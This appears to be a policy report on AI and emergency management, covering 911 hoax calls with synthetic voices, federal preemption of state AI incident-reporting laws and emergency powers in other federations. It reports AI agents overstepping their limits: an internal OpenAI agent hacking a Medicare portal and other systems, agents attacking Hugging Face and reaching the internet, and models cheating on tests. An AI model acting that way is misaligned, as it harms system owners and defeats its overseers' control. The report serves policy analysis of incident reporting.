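A fully staffed 911 centre can probably cope with a moderate rise in hoax calls, but a large wave would overwhelm almost any centre. Many centres are so short of staff that they answer real emergencies too slowly on an ordinary day. The callers in the best-known wave so far, who falsely reported gunmen at American universities in August 2025, seem to have used their own voices. AI-made pictures and videos have also drawn police to fake emergencies, but less often.

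### How a centre answers a call

Cities, counties or groups of local governments usually run 911 centres. The telephone network sends each 911 call to the centre that covers the caller's location. A call-taker asks what has happened and where, and a dispatcher sends police, firefighters or an ambulance by radio. In a small centre, one person may do both jobs. The same staff often also answer the police's non-emergency number, which many hoaxers use.

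The main standard for answering 911 calls comes from NENA, the association of 911 professionals. It requires centres to answer 90% of calls within 15 seconds and recommends answering 95% within 20 seconds, according to Morgan 911's *Learn more about NENA Standards*. The standard binds a centre only where a state or local authority adopts it. The Utah Communications Authority, for example, requires every centre in the state to meet both times.

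Few centres seemed able to meet such targets in 2023, according to NFPA Journal (2023), which also noted that no scientific evidence supports these exact times. FOX 5 Atlanta's *Atlanta's E911 center slashes response times, aims for national standards* reported that Atlanta cut its average answer time from more than 24 seconds in 2023 to about 10 in 2025 but still fell short. Los Angeles police answered about 2.40 million of the roughly 2.95 million 911 calls they received in 2024, or 81%, according to LAPD (2026). Many of the other callers presumably hung up before anyone answered.

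Understaffing is the main reason 911 centres could struggle with a surge of hoaxes. On average, a quarter of positions were vacant between 2019 and 2022, according to the International Academies of Emergency Dispatch's *Results of a Nationwide 911 Staffing Survey* (2023). Hiring has since improved a little. In a 2025 survey reported by EMS1, 74% of centres had open positions, down from 82% a year earlier, but managers now considered burnout a bigger problem than recruitment.

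### Swatting, and what AI changes

Swatting is a false report of a shooting, bomb or hostage-taking that is meant to send armed police to someone's address. In 2017, police in Wichita, Kansas, shot and killed an unarmed man at his home after a hoaxer reported a murder and hostages there. Early targets were often rivals in online games, but the FBI now sees coordinated hoaxes against schools, hospitals and public buildings in many places at once.

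Hoax calls were cheap before AI. Online groups sell them for about $50 to $75 each, according to the Public Safety Threat Alliance's *Public Safety Threat Report* (2026). But a human hoaxer can hold only one conversation at a time, while AI software could hold dozens, each in a different synthetic voice. It could also speak fluent English on behalf of someone who speaks none, or use a language for which the centre has to find an interpreter.

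Fake pictures and cloned voices can also fool an honest person into calling 911. The caller is genuinely frightened and gives a real name from a real phone, so nothing about the call itself would make a call-taker suspicious.

### Which hoaxes really used AI?

Between 21 and 25 August 2025, an online group called Purgatory very likely made false reports about at least 10 universities, according to the Center for Internet Security's *Information Sharing Following College Active Shooter Reports*. The callers often described a gunman in the library and sometimes played gunshot sounds. Hollingsworth and Demillo (2025) reported in *Waves of fake threats to colleges put students on edge* that about 50 campuses had received hoax threats by mid-September.

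The New York Post described the August calls as "AI-enhanced", and the Center for Internet Security's *Here's who is behind terrifying AI-enhanced 'swatting' spree at US universities* (2025) repeats the label. The center's own detailed account does not mention AI. On 21 August, researchers at GPAHE, a nonprofit that tracks extremist groups, listened as a young man phoned one university after another while his friends laughed, adding the sound of a shotgun blast to some calls. This is strong evidence that the group did not need synthetic voices, though it could have used them in some calls.

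The evidence of computer-generated voices is better in the case of Torswats, a Telegram account that sold swatting calls. It posted recordings of its calls to schools, homes and businesses. Some of these calls led to lockdowns or an armed response. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 524* notes that nobody has identified the exact tool, so it may have been ordinary text-to-speech software.

The only large survey relies on what call-takers heard. The Public Safety Threat Alliance and APCO, an association of emergency communications staff, collected 766 responses between December 2025 and January 2026. At least one swatting incident in the previous year was reported by 641 respondents, and 68 reported more than ten. Staff also reported 262 encounters with voices they took to be AI because of a robotic tone, flat delivery or odd phrasing. The true number could be higher or lower, because a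 bad internet line or a person reading from a script can sound like that too, while the best synthetic voices do not. Centres that had suffered hoaxes may also have been more likely to answer.

AI use is much clearer in the "homeless intruder" prank of autumn 2025, in which people sent relatives an AI-made picture of a stranger in their home. In Maryland that October, a woman messaged her husband about a break-in at their home, and he called 911. While officers were on their way, she sent him a picture of a man lying on their couch. He told the call-taker, and about eight police cars raced to the house. Officers found her alone with a phone on a tripod aimed at the front door. She admitted using AI, according to The MoCo Show, and police charged her with making a false report. Particle.news' *Police Warn Viral AI 'Homeless Intruder' Prank Is Triggering Real 911 Calls* reported that police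 in Round Rock, Texas, linked two more home-invasion calls to the prank.

The cases from 2026 vary in how certain they are:

- In March, a man in Lake Mary, Florida, showed a sheriff's deputy a video of people getting into his patrol car. Investigators found that it was AI-made, and police arrested a 22-year-old, according to True Crime News' *Man arrested for creating deepfake video to prank cop* (2026).
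- The same month, police dispatchers received a bomb threat and a demand for $10,000 in what the alliance describes as an AI-generated voice. Nobody could trace the call.
- In July, scammers phoned a resident of Boone County, Missouri, with what authorities called an AI imitation of his or her daughter's voice and claimed to have kidnapped her. Police found the daughter safe in another city, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 1615*.

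The Missouri scammers wanted a ransom and had no reason to involve the police. Axios' *AI scams create new risks for police* (2025) describes a similar scam in Lawrence, Kansas, in late 2025 that led officers to track a woman's phone and pull over a car. If such scams become common, 911 centres will receive many false alarms from the victims.

### How quickly a queue builds up

Call centres estimate waiting times with the Erlang C formula. Los Angeles police used an Erlang calculator to work out that they need 100 operators over each 24 hours to answer an average of 332 emergency calls an hour on time. The example below uses invented figures for a smaller centre.

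The formula uses these quantities:

- λ is the number of calls that arrive in an hour.
- T is the average length of a call, here 150 seconds.
- c is the number of call-takers, here 10.
- a is the workload, or the average number of call-takers needed at once. It equals λ × T ÷ 3,600.
- t is the target answer time, here 15 seconds.
- P is the probability that a caller has to wait at all.
- W is a quantity used to calculate P.

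The calculation has three steps:

W = (a^c ÷ c!) × c ÷ (c − a)

P = W ÷ (1 + a + a²/2! + … + a^(c−1)/(c−1)! + W)

Share answered in time = 1 − P × e^(−(c − a) × t ÷ T)

Here c! means c × (c − 1) × … × 1, and e is about 2.718. With 120 calls an hour, the workload is 120 × 150 ÷ 3,600 = 5, so half the staff are busy on average. The steps then give:

W = (5^10 ÷ 10!) × 10 ÷ 5 = 5.38

P = 5.38 ÷ (143.69 + 5.38) = 0.036

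Share answered in time = 1 − 0.036 × e^(−0.5) = 0.978, or about 98%

The table repeats the calculation for more calls and for a centre with two of its ten seats empty.

| Calls an hour | Call-takers | Workload (a) | Callers who have to wait | Answered within 15 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 10 | 5 | 4% | 98% |
| 180 (60 hoaxes) | 10 | 7.5 | 31% | 76% |
| 240 (120 hoaxes) | 10 | 10 | Nearly all | The queue grows without limit |
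| 120 | 8 | 5 | 17% | 88% |
| 180 (60 hoaxes) | 8 | 7.5 | 81% | 23% |

One hoax a minute would push the fully staffed centre below the 90% standard, and two more call-takers would bring it back to 94%. With two seats empty, fewer than at the average vacancy rate, the centre would miss the standard even without hoaxes. One hoax a minute would then leave more than three-quarters of callers waiting longer than 15 seconds.

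The formula assumes that calls arrive independently and that nobody hangs up. In practice, the queue would not grow for ever because some callers would give up, including some with real emergencies such as heart attacks. Hoaxes also tend to come in bursts, and a call-taker would probably stay on the line with a supposed witness to a shooting for longer than 150 seconds.

A single hoax can also produce a surge. After the first report of a gunman at the University of Arkansas on 25 August 2025, campus police received more than 300 calls on landlines and more than 30 through 911, according to KUAF's *Shooter reported on University of Arkansas campus, officials say hoax likely* (2025). It isn't clear how many came from hoaxers rather than frightened people. At 150 seconds each, 330 calls would keep ten call-takers busy for more than 80 minutes. Axios' *Police find no evidence of campus shooting*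 (2025) reported that officers from five other agencies helped campus police search seven buildings and found nothing.

### Checking who is calling

In the alliance's survey, 549 respondents named faked caller ID as an obstacle to checking a call. Since 2021, federal rules have required large telephone companies to attach a digital signature to calls on their internet-based networks. The signature shows how confident the company is that the caller has the right to use the number displayed. Older networks can't carry the signature. The signature also identifies a number, not a person, so a call from a hijacked account can pass the check. The Center for Internet Security found that swatting groups often buy such accounts.

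A caller's location is harder to fake than a voice. Because 911 calls go to the centre near the caller, a hoaxer in another state usually has to call the police's ordinary number. One company, TDR Technology Solutions, sells a system that answers suspicious calls to those numbers with a recording telling the caller to hang up and dial 911. That would stop many hoaxes, but it could also turn away a mother in Ohio whose son has texted her from a locked classroom in Kansas, and her 911 call would reach a centre in Ohio.

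### Sharing calls with neighbours and machines

An overloaded centre can send calls to a neighbouring one. Suppose the ten-person centre with 60 hoaxes an hour could share all its calls with an equally large neighbour that had none. By the same formula, the 20 call-takers would answer 98% of calls within 15 seconds. Even if both centres had 60 hoaxes an hour, together they would answer 90% in that time. In practice, the neighbour's staff might not know the local streets or be able to enter a call in the other centre's dispatch system. Sharing also stops working once every centre in the region is full.

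AI can take some of the routine work. CISA (2025) lists voice assistants that handle large numbers of calls and tools that translate a caller's speech in real time. In the example, taking 60 routine calls an hour off the call-takers would offset 60 hoaxes of the same length. But AI seldom answers 911 calls directly, according to the Independent Tribune's *Emergency assistance*.

New Orleans has used AI on some incoming 911 calls for about two years (Northeastern University, *911 gets an AI assist*). It does so only when staff are busy, and only for calls from within 200 metres of a crash that someone has already reported. Many people phone about the same crash, so this saves a lot of time. But the tool has to recognise when a nearby caller is reporting something else, such as a stroke.

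There is little public evidence on how often such tools make mistakes. A tool that handled 60 calls an hour and wrongly treated one in 1,000 as routine would delay help for someone more than once a day. A centre should therefore measure a tool's errors before giving it more work, and let any caller reach a person at any point.

The public also has to believe that a person will answer. In late July 2026, a newspaper wrongly reported that New Orleans was replacing its call-takers with AI, and national media repeated the story. In August the city's 911 agency had to reassure residents, according to Axios' *No, AI isn't answering all of New Orleans' 911 calls* (2026).

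### Should police wait until they are sure?

A sceptical dispatcher can spot signs of a hoax during the call, as one did in August 2025 when someone made a false report about Kansas State University. The caller got the university's name wrong and used the non-emergency number, and the gunfire sounded as if it came from a television. The dispatcher asked why nobody else was calling. Police still went to the library, but dispatchers told them that the report might be false.

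Sending officers immediately and telling them the report may be a hoax is better than holding them back until someone has verified it. In a real shooting, a few minutes' delay could lead to more deaths, and even a careful call-taker will sometimes be wrong. Officers who know the report is in doubt can still arrive quickly, but they have a reason to look before they break down a door. Meanwhile, the centre can check security cameras or ring somebody in the building.

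AI will make some of the usual signs of a hoax less useful. The FBI's warning signs include mispronounced street names, vague answers and a caller who sounds as if he is reading a script, but a good language model could avoid all three. The agency also lists the absence of other callers, but software could imitate twenty witnesses with different voices. Call-takers should therefore give more weight to how many 911 calls come from phones near the scene. That test would not catch the Maryland prank, in which the caller believed what he was reporting.

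### When hoaxes hit many counties at once

When hoaxes hit several counties, each police department decides how to respond in its own area, and no single office commands the overall response. State 911 offices generally distribute funding and set standards, as Utah's does, but they do not direct police. The state emergency office could open its operations centre if the hoaxes were using up mutual aid. The FBI investigates hoaxes that cross state lines.

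The FBI has run a national database of swatting incidents since 1 May 2023. It is meant to follow each incident from beginning to end, so that an agency can see whether others are receiving the same calls. Police agencies and fusion centres with access to the FBI's secure portal can take part, according to an FBI announcement (2023). By September 2025, hundreds of agencies had reported thousands of incidents. Participation is voluntary, and the announcement does not mention 911 centres that are independent of the police. In the alliance's survey, 60 respondents could not say how many swatting incidents they had handled.

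Informal warnings can travel faster. GPAHE's researchers phoned Bucknell University as soon as they heard the hoaxer call it, and the Center for Internet Security's analysts alerted police several times after hearing calls live. But the center's written report for MS-ISAC members came out on 27 August, two days after the last of the calls it described. AI developers' incident reports would not make up for this delay, because a hoax call would almost never meet SB 53's test for a critical safety incident.

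A state 911 office could do more about hoax calls without new powers over the police. The hoax caller's description of a gunman at Kansas State was nearly identical to those given in other university towns. If the first centre to receive such a call sent the details to its state office, the office could pass them to every other centre in the state and to its counterparts elsewhere within minutes. The message should tell call-takers to keep sending officers, since someone might report a real attack the same day in similar words.

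## Could federal law take away the states' role?

Congress could end most of the states' role in regulating AI developers, including the reports California now requires, but it had not done so by early December 2026. The president cannot end that role alone. The leading bill of 2026 would replace state rules on what developers must disclose and report. A governor could probably still order a dangerous model shut down, but the bill is unclear about related demands for information.

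### How federal law displaces state law

Congress can expressly preempt state law by writing into a statute that states may not regulate a subject. For example, a 1978 law forbids states from regulating airline fares and routes.

Federal law can also occupy a whole field, leaving no room for state rules even if Congress never said so. In a 1983 case about California's ban on new nuclear plants, the Supreme Court found that the federal government had occupied the field of nuclear safety. It upheld the ban anyway, because California's stated aim was to avoid the cost of reactors that had nowhere to send their waste.

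The third kind of preemption, conflict preemption, applies when a company cannot obey both state and federal law, or when the state's rule obstructs the purpose of the federal one. In *Geier v. American Honda* (2000), the Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit under local law that blamed Honda for not installing an airbag, because federal regulators had deliberately let carmakers choose between airbags and other restraints.

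None of these currently threatens SB 53, because Congress has passed no law on the safety of frontier models. The testing under President Trump's June 2026 order is voluntary, so a company can take part and still report to Cal OES.

An executive order directs how federal officials use powers they already have. It cannot override a state law unless the Constitution or Congress has given the president that power. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that President George W. Bush could not make Texas courts reconsider a murder case to comply with an international ruling. Courts have let some agreements between a president and foreign governments override state law, so an AI agreement with China might affect state rules in a way that a purely domestic order would not.

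### The attempts of 2025

House Republicans first tried to stop state AI laws with a ten-year moratorium in a budget bill. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Legis1's *This Week in AI on Capitol Hill*. That November, House leaders considered adding preemption to the annual defence bill, with Trump's public support (Alvarez, 2025, *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks*). Congress left preemption out of that bill too.

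Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025 directing the attorney general to set up an AI Litigation Task Force to challenge state laws in court. This task force is separate from the White House one announced in October 2026. The order also directed the Commerce Department to list state laws it considered onerous, and threatened some of those states' broadband money.

The most relevant part for emergency offices was an instruction to the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national reporting and disclosure standard for AI models that would override state standards. The commission regulates broadcasting and telephones. It can displace state law only on subjects Congress has assigned to it, and it is doubtful that AI safety is one of them.

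The order also asked for a draft federal law that would not preempt state rules on child safety, data centre infrastructure or a state's own use of AI. These exemptions did not limit the lawsuits, and they did not mention incident reporting or emergency powers.

### The fight over Colorado's law

In 2024, Colorado passed a law against discrimination by AI systems that help decide who gets a job, a loan or a home. Trump criticised the law by name in his order. In April 2026, Elon Musk's company xAI sued to block it, and the Justice Department joined the case on xAI's side, arguing that the law violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection. Colorado's legislature replaced the law with a narrower one in May, before any court had ruled on these arguments.

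The case is a poor guide to how SB 53 would fare, because a law about discrimination raises different constitutional questions from a duty to report a stolen model. But Colorado's retreat suggests that a federal lawsuit can pressure a state even when no federal statute overrides its law.

### The Great American AI Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a draft of the Great American AI Act on 4 June 2026. The draft would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models. This clause is in section 121, according to eWeek's *AI Regulation Preemption Bill Could Reshape Enterprise Compliance*. States could still have enforced laws on what happens once a model is in use, according to The Daily Signal's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI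 Regulations*.

That line would be awkward for AI incidents. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test, and one of the models they ran on was unreleased. A state rule to prevent another such attack would probably count as regulating development.

Trahan's office said the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would be "federalized", and that state attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that the draft itself did not distinguish between federalising a law and preempting it. Incident reports would have gone to CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, according to Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026).

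Brad Carson, who heads the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), told Roll Call that preemption would be a "generational mistake". Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI preferred the draft's safety rules to those in any earlier federal proposal. But he concluded in *Congress Should Do Something* (2026) that preemption this broad would make the bill do more harm than good.

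### The FRONTIER Act

Seven weeks later, the same sponsors introduced a narrower bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). It would preempt state rules for developers on disclosing catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reporting. Unlike the June draft, it has no three-year limit, so states would lose less authority but might lose it permanently.

The bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers. California could argue that SB 53's obligations are not new, since the law is already in force. But according to *Congress Moves at Tech Pace*, an online commentary, the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 among the laws the bill would displace. Congress could avoid years of litigation by deleting or defining the word "new".

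In return, the federal government would learn more than Cal OES does now. Developers would have 72 hours to report a critical safety incident to a new under secretary of commerce for AI security. The theft of a model or a loss of control would qualify even if nobody was hurt. The attack on Hugging Face would probably have counted, although the bill does not define loss of control and OpenAI might have disputed that the term applied.

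A state attorney general could opt in to receive these reports, along with the quarterly summaries of risks from models that companies use internally, but a state emergency office could not. California Attorney General Rob Bonta, who is suing OpenAI, could therefore get a report, while Cal OES, which might have to warn a hospital, would depend on him to pass it on. The bill sets no deadline for sending reports to the states.

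The under secretary would have 180 days to open the federal reporting system, but nothing in the bill delays preemption until then. For up to six months, California might be unable to enforce its own reporting rule while developers had no federal portal to use. A separate duty to warn a law enforcement agency within 24 hours of discovering an imminent danger would not fully replace either the state rule or the federal system.

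King, in *The FRONTIER Act Is Congress's Best*, praised the bill for leaving technical standards to licensed outside assessors instead of fixing them in law. The consumer group Public Knowledge called it the best proposal so far (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Public Knowledge Calls the FRONTIER Act “the best proposal (so far)*). ARI thought it was better than the draft but still needed "critical changes" (*FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, 2026).

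*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office*, a critical online essay, predicts that the under secretary's office would be underpowered. It also notes that the under secretary could raise the computing threshold but not lower it. If developers learned to build dangerous models with less computing power, the federal rule would not cover them, and states could not fill the gap with their own reporting rules.

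### What changed in November

On 19 November 2026, Trahan proposed revisions, and an outline of another bill, the SAFE AI Act, appeared. Both would let states keep their own stronger rules. This was a large change for Trahan, who had proposed suspending such rules five months earlier.

The plans under discussion also include an Office of AI Security in the Commerce Department, which would receive reports of near misses, events that could have caused serious harm but didn't. OpenAI's discovery in May that its agents had reached the internet might have been one. The definition matters because reports of every test an AI cheated on would make the serious ones hard to find.

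The table compares the proposals. The answers for November are tentative, because an outline leaves many details open.

| Proposal | Would reports to Cal OES continue? | Would states receive federal reports? | Who could order a shutdown? | Would attorneys general keep their general powers? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moratorium, 2025 | No | No, it created none | Governors, under general emergency laws | Mostly |
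| Executive order, December 2025 | Yes, unless a court blocked SB 53 | No, it created none | Governors, as now | Yes |
| Great American AI Act draft, June 2026 | Probably not | Unclear | Governors, at least for models already in use | Mostly, and they could enforce the federal standards |
| FRONTIER Act, July 2026 | Probably not | Attorneys general who opt in | The commerce secretary, and probably governors | Yes |
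| Trahan's revisions and SAFE AI Act outline, November 2026 | Probably, where state rules are stronger | Unclear | Unclear | Probably |

### What the new Congress might do

The FRONTIER Act was still in the House Energy and Commerce Committee in September, according to LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026). That month, Trahan and Representative Don Beyer led a bipartisan appeal to House leaders to act immediately (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, *Trahan, Beyer Lead Bipartisan Push for House Leaders to Act Immediately*, 2026). Lawmakers of both parties were worried about developers losing control of their models and were offering plans, according to LaCasse's *Autonomous cyberattacks fuel US Congress' AI focus through 2026 midterms and beyond* (2026).

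Any bill that has not passed when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse. Democrats will then control both houses. Trahan's change of position makes the next bill more likely to leave room for state rules, but Trump would have to sign it, and his White House has kept pressing for preemption. A compromise might preempt a few narrow subjects in exchange for strong federal duties. Emergency offices should watch how such a bill treats incident reporting, because the FRONTIER Act already lists it among the subjects states would give up.

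### Would governors keep their emergency powers?

Most of the debate concerns rules that apply to every developer, such as a requirement to file reports, and few of the bills address orders to a single company, such as an order to stop a model that is disabling water pumps.

Much of what a governor does in an emergency would be safe under any of them, because sending the National Guard to a hospital, disconnecting state computers or evacuating a town does not regulate an AI developer. The governor's power to give orders to the developer is less certain.

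Under the FRONTIER Act, a governor could probably still order a company to stop running a model, since a shutdown is not a disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But the governor might also need to know where the copies were running and what the logs contained, and the company could argue that demanding this information amounted to requiring an incident report. The bill protects general laws that do not target AI developers, such as California's Emergency Services Act, but an order addressed to a single AI company might look targeted. In the worst case, a governor could order a company to shut down a model but could not require it to confirm that it had done so.

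The bill would similarly split the reforms Newsom's administration proposed in November. It might let the state have the power to order a shutdown, but it would probably block wider incident reports and outside tests of companies' shutdown procedures.

The bill would let the U.S. commerce secretary order the shutdown of a model that presented an imminent catastrophic risk. A provisional order could last up to 45 days, and the secretary could issue it without advance notice if there was no time to give it. A final order would last 90 days, and the secretary could renew it. The penalty for disobeying an order could reach $10 million a day, compared with the $1,000 fine in California's emergency law. The order would also bind anyone who knowingly helped the developer keep the model running, which could include cloud companies in other states.

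But the bill's test for catastrophic risk is as demanding as SB 53's. If AI agents shut down pumps in three counties, the incident might not meet it, and a governor would still have reason to act.

The bill makes this procedure the only way for federal officials, including the president, to restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. This responds to a practice ARI (2026) described in August, in which the administration was regularly preventing releases of frontier models under criteria it had not specified. The clause does not mention governors, which suggests their powers would remain.

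Conflict preemption could still block a state's order. Suppose the commerce secretary reviewed a model, decided against a full shutdown and let hospitals keep using it under supervision. If a governor then ordered it shut down everywhere, the company could cite the airbag case and argue that the state was overriding a deliberate federal choice. That argument would be much weaker if the secretary had not considered the matter.

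Congress could prevent most of these disputes with one sentence stating that the act does not limit a governor's power to protect life and property in a declared emergency, including by demanding information, unless a federal order about the same model says otherwise.

### One national rule or fifty?

Supporters of a single federal rule point first to uniformity. Representative Scott Peters, a co-sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, contrasted it with a "fifty-state patchwork" in *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026). So far there are only three similar state laws, but more could follow.

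Expertise is a better argument, since few states will ever employ people who can judge whether a model deceived its developer.

National security is another reason for some central control, because foreign spies might steal the reports. That risk is a good reason to limit who sees the most sensitive reports, but a weaker reason not to tell a state that an uncontrolled AI agent is operating in its hospitals.

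The sponsors also say a national standard would help the United States stay ahead of China. Conflicting rules on how to build a model might well slow American companies, but the same argument doesn't apply to incident reports. The FRONTIER Act would itself require them within 72 hours, so its sponsors evidently think developers can handle them.

The states' simplest reply is that no federal law exists. If Congress had passed the moratorium in 2025, California could not have enforced SB 53, and developers would have had no legal duty to report a critical safety incident to anyone in the United States. Critics in Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026) similarly said the June draft would take away tools that states were already using.

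States also have to deal with the harm, and it makes little sense to withhold the developer's report from the people who respond first.

The FRONTIER Act is good evidence that state experiments are useful. Its definition of a critical safety incident closely follows California's but drops the injury requirement from two categories. Its 72-hour deadline and reasonable-belief test match Illinois's, and its quarterly summaries match California's. Congress could see how these rules worked because three states had tried to write them. If it permanently banned state reporting rules, it could no longer learn from the states' mistakes.

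### A federal minimum with shared reports

Congress could set a minimum standard, let states go further, and require that every report go to the affected states. It did something close to this for dangerous chemicals in 1986. A company that spills more than a set amount of a listed chemical must immediately tell state and local emergency planners, and many spills also require a call to the federal government. The law generally leaves stricter state rules in place.

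If an AI agent interfered with equipment at a hospital in Nebraska, which has no frontier AI reporting law, the developer would now report to California and, from January, to New York and Illinois. Nebraska's emergency agency might get no official notice. Under the FRONTIER Act, Nebraska's attorney general could receive a copy of the report after opting in. If reports were shared with state emergency agencies, Nebraska's would get the same notice as the federal government at the same time. States without their own reporting laws would therefore gain the most.

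The arrangement has two weaknesses. First, sharing more copies makes leaks more likely, so Congress should separate the short notice of an incident, which every affected state needs, from the detailed summaries of unreleased models, which very few people should see. Second, lawyers would argue about which state rules count as stronger. A state might require a phone call within six hours but allow a month for the written report. Congress could avoid this dispute by judging each requirement separately, so that the six-hour rule would stand and the federal 72-hour deadline would replace the state's one-month deadline.

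Companies would still face some variation in reporting rules, but they could send the basic facts to everyone on one federal form. That variation seems acceptable if it lets California ask for an earlier warning should the federal rule prove too slow. Preempting the states' reporting rules would make more sense once the federal system had handled several real incidents and emergency offices had received its reports in time to use them.

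## How do other federations and devolved systems divide emergency powers over AI?

In Australia, Canada, Germany and the United Kingdom, as in the United States, local and regional governments handle most emergencies, but power over AI companies lies mainly with the national governments and, in Germany's case, with the European Union. None of the four countries appears to have a state, provincial or regional office that, like Cal OES in California, receives incident reports from frontier developers.

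| | Australia | Canada | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who declares an emergency? | States and territories; the governor-general for a national emergency | Municipalities and provinces; the federal cabinet for a national emergency | Usually a district or city | UK ministers, through emergency regulations |
| Who commands? | State police and emergency services | Local and provincial services | The head of the district or city | Local responders, with ministers above them in a large crisis |
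| Who must receive a frontier developer's incident report? | Nobody yet; the government plans a federal regulator | Apparently nobody | The European Commission's AI Office | Nobody |
| What if the levels disagree? | Canberra can sometimes declare without a state's request | Ottawa must consult, and sometimes needs a province's agreement | The states' chamber of parliament can end a federal deployment | London must consult unless the matter is urgent, and can then decide |

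### Australia

Each Australian state and territory has its own emergency law. In New South Wales, the premier can declare a state of emergency for up to 30 days. The state's plans make particular agencies responsible for fires and floods. A senior police officer takes control of emergencies that the plans don't assign to any agency, which might include one caused by a runaway AI agent.

Australia's national government mostly supplies money, information and military help. Since 2020, the governor-general has been able to declare a national emergency on the prime minister's advice. The affected states normally request the declaration, but the prime minister can proceed without a request in some cases, such as when the emergency harms the national government's own interests. A declaration makes existing federal powers easier to use, but it does not give the national government command of a state's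 police or firefighters.

During the floods of March 2022, Scott Morrison became the first Australian prime minister to propose a national emergency declaration, which was to cover New South Wales and Queensland. Queensland's premier, Annastacia Palaszczuk, objected that the worst had passed, and the declaration covered only New South Wales. Morrison could perhaps have insisted, but he would have gained little because Queensland's own services were carrying out the flood response there.

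### The breach of the Medicare portal

Australia's first known break-in by a runaway AI agent involved Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Early on 19 June 2026 in eastern Australia (18 June in the United States), an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards of public models was researching medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the agent tried and failed to get unpublished data from a national health statistics agency, then hacked into a Medicare statistics portal and retrieved both public and non-public data.

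OpenAI found the breach only when it searched billions of past test and training runs, and its security team had recorded it by 12 August. At 2:42 a.m. on 10 September, the company emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, at an address meant for security tips from the public. The company wrote that the model had run commands on the server, read parts of the server's program files and settings, and created a small test file. OpenAI had found no evidence that the model had seen patients' records.

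Services Australia staff found the email the afternoon after it arrived, during a daily inbox check. They began testing the claim after the weekend and confirmed the flaw on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator and the Australian AI Safety Institute, which evaluates models, learned of the breach nine days after the email arrived.

So about 92 days passed between the breach and the news reaching the prime minister's office:

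- 54 days before OpenAI had recorded the breach
- 29 days before it told Services Australia
- 9 days inside the Australian government

A 72-hour reporting rule that started on 12 August would have brought the warning forward by almost four weeks. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54 days. The rule would not have stopped the email from sitting unread, so a reporting law also needs to name a recipient with staff on duty at night.

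Fischer and Presta (2026) observe in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies currently decide what to report after such incidents, when and how. OpenAI's choice of inbox is a good example. In *How we will do better for Australia*, published on 28 September 2026, OpenAI apologised for the access and for its handling of the response.

### Were the Australian states told?

All the bodies that Information Age lists as learning of the breach within nine days are federal. The government then ordered a rapid review by the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), the cyber coordinator, the AI Safety Institute, Services Australia and the Australian Signals Directorate (the national cyber intelligence agency). PM&C's *Terms of Reference* asked them to examine "Commonwealth [federal] governance and information-sharing arrangements" and did not mention the states.

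That is understandable, because Medicare is a federal scheme and no state could have repaired the portal. But the states run public hospitals, which hold far more sensitive records. The agent had tried one health agency before it reached Medicare, and Bot Mutiny's *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026) cites a Guardian report that it also got into three other systems. A short warning would have let state technicians check their logs for the same methods.

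### Australia's proposed rules

On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations and announced plans for an AI safety regulator. According to ABC News' *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach* (2026), frontier AI companies would have to notify the government rapidly of incidents, including misaligned behaviour, in which a model acts against its developer's intentions. They would also have to keep security controls in place during development as well as after release, which matters because the Medicare agent was internal.

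The regulator could fine companies that failed to report or refused independent checks, which the AI Safety Institute would carry out, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). The government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The recommendations are more tentative than the announcement. According to Bot Mutiny, the third is only that the government "consider" mandatory reporting with deadlines. The fourth would ease developers' fear of lawsuits by legally protecting those that disclose incidents and near misses. It is modelled on Australia's "limited use" rules, which generally bar regulators from using information against a company that voluntarily gave it to the cyber coordinator.

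The eighth recommendation, by contrast, is to explore a new crime for companies that develop a harmful model and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. The two could work together if the protection covered only the report itself and left prosecutors free to find other evidence. The government has not published the full review, so it is hard to tell how it would balance them.

### Canada

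In Canada, cities and towns respond to emergencies first, then the provinces. Each province has its own emergency law. In British Columbia, for example, a municipality can declare a local emergency and a provincial minister can declare one for the whole province. Federal agencies may help in a provincial emergency only if the province asks for help or has already agreed to it.

Canada's federal Emergencies Act of 1988 is for situations that no other Canadian law can deal with. Its "public welfare emergency" category covers accidents, diseases and natural disasters, and an AI agent escaping by mistake would probably count as an accident. Before declaring such an emergency, the federal cabinet must consult every directly affected province. If the effects are mainly in one province, that province must also confirm that the emergency exceeds its capacity or authority.

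If an AI agent shut down hospitals only in Nova Scotia, Canada's federal government could not declare a public welfare emergency unless the province agreed that it needed one. If the agent shut down hospitals in five provinces, the federal government would have to consult all five but could overrule them. Parliament would then have to vote on the declaration, which would expire after 90 days unless the government renewed it.

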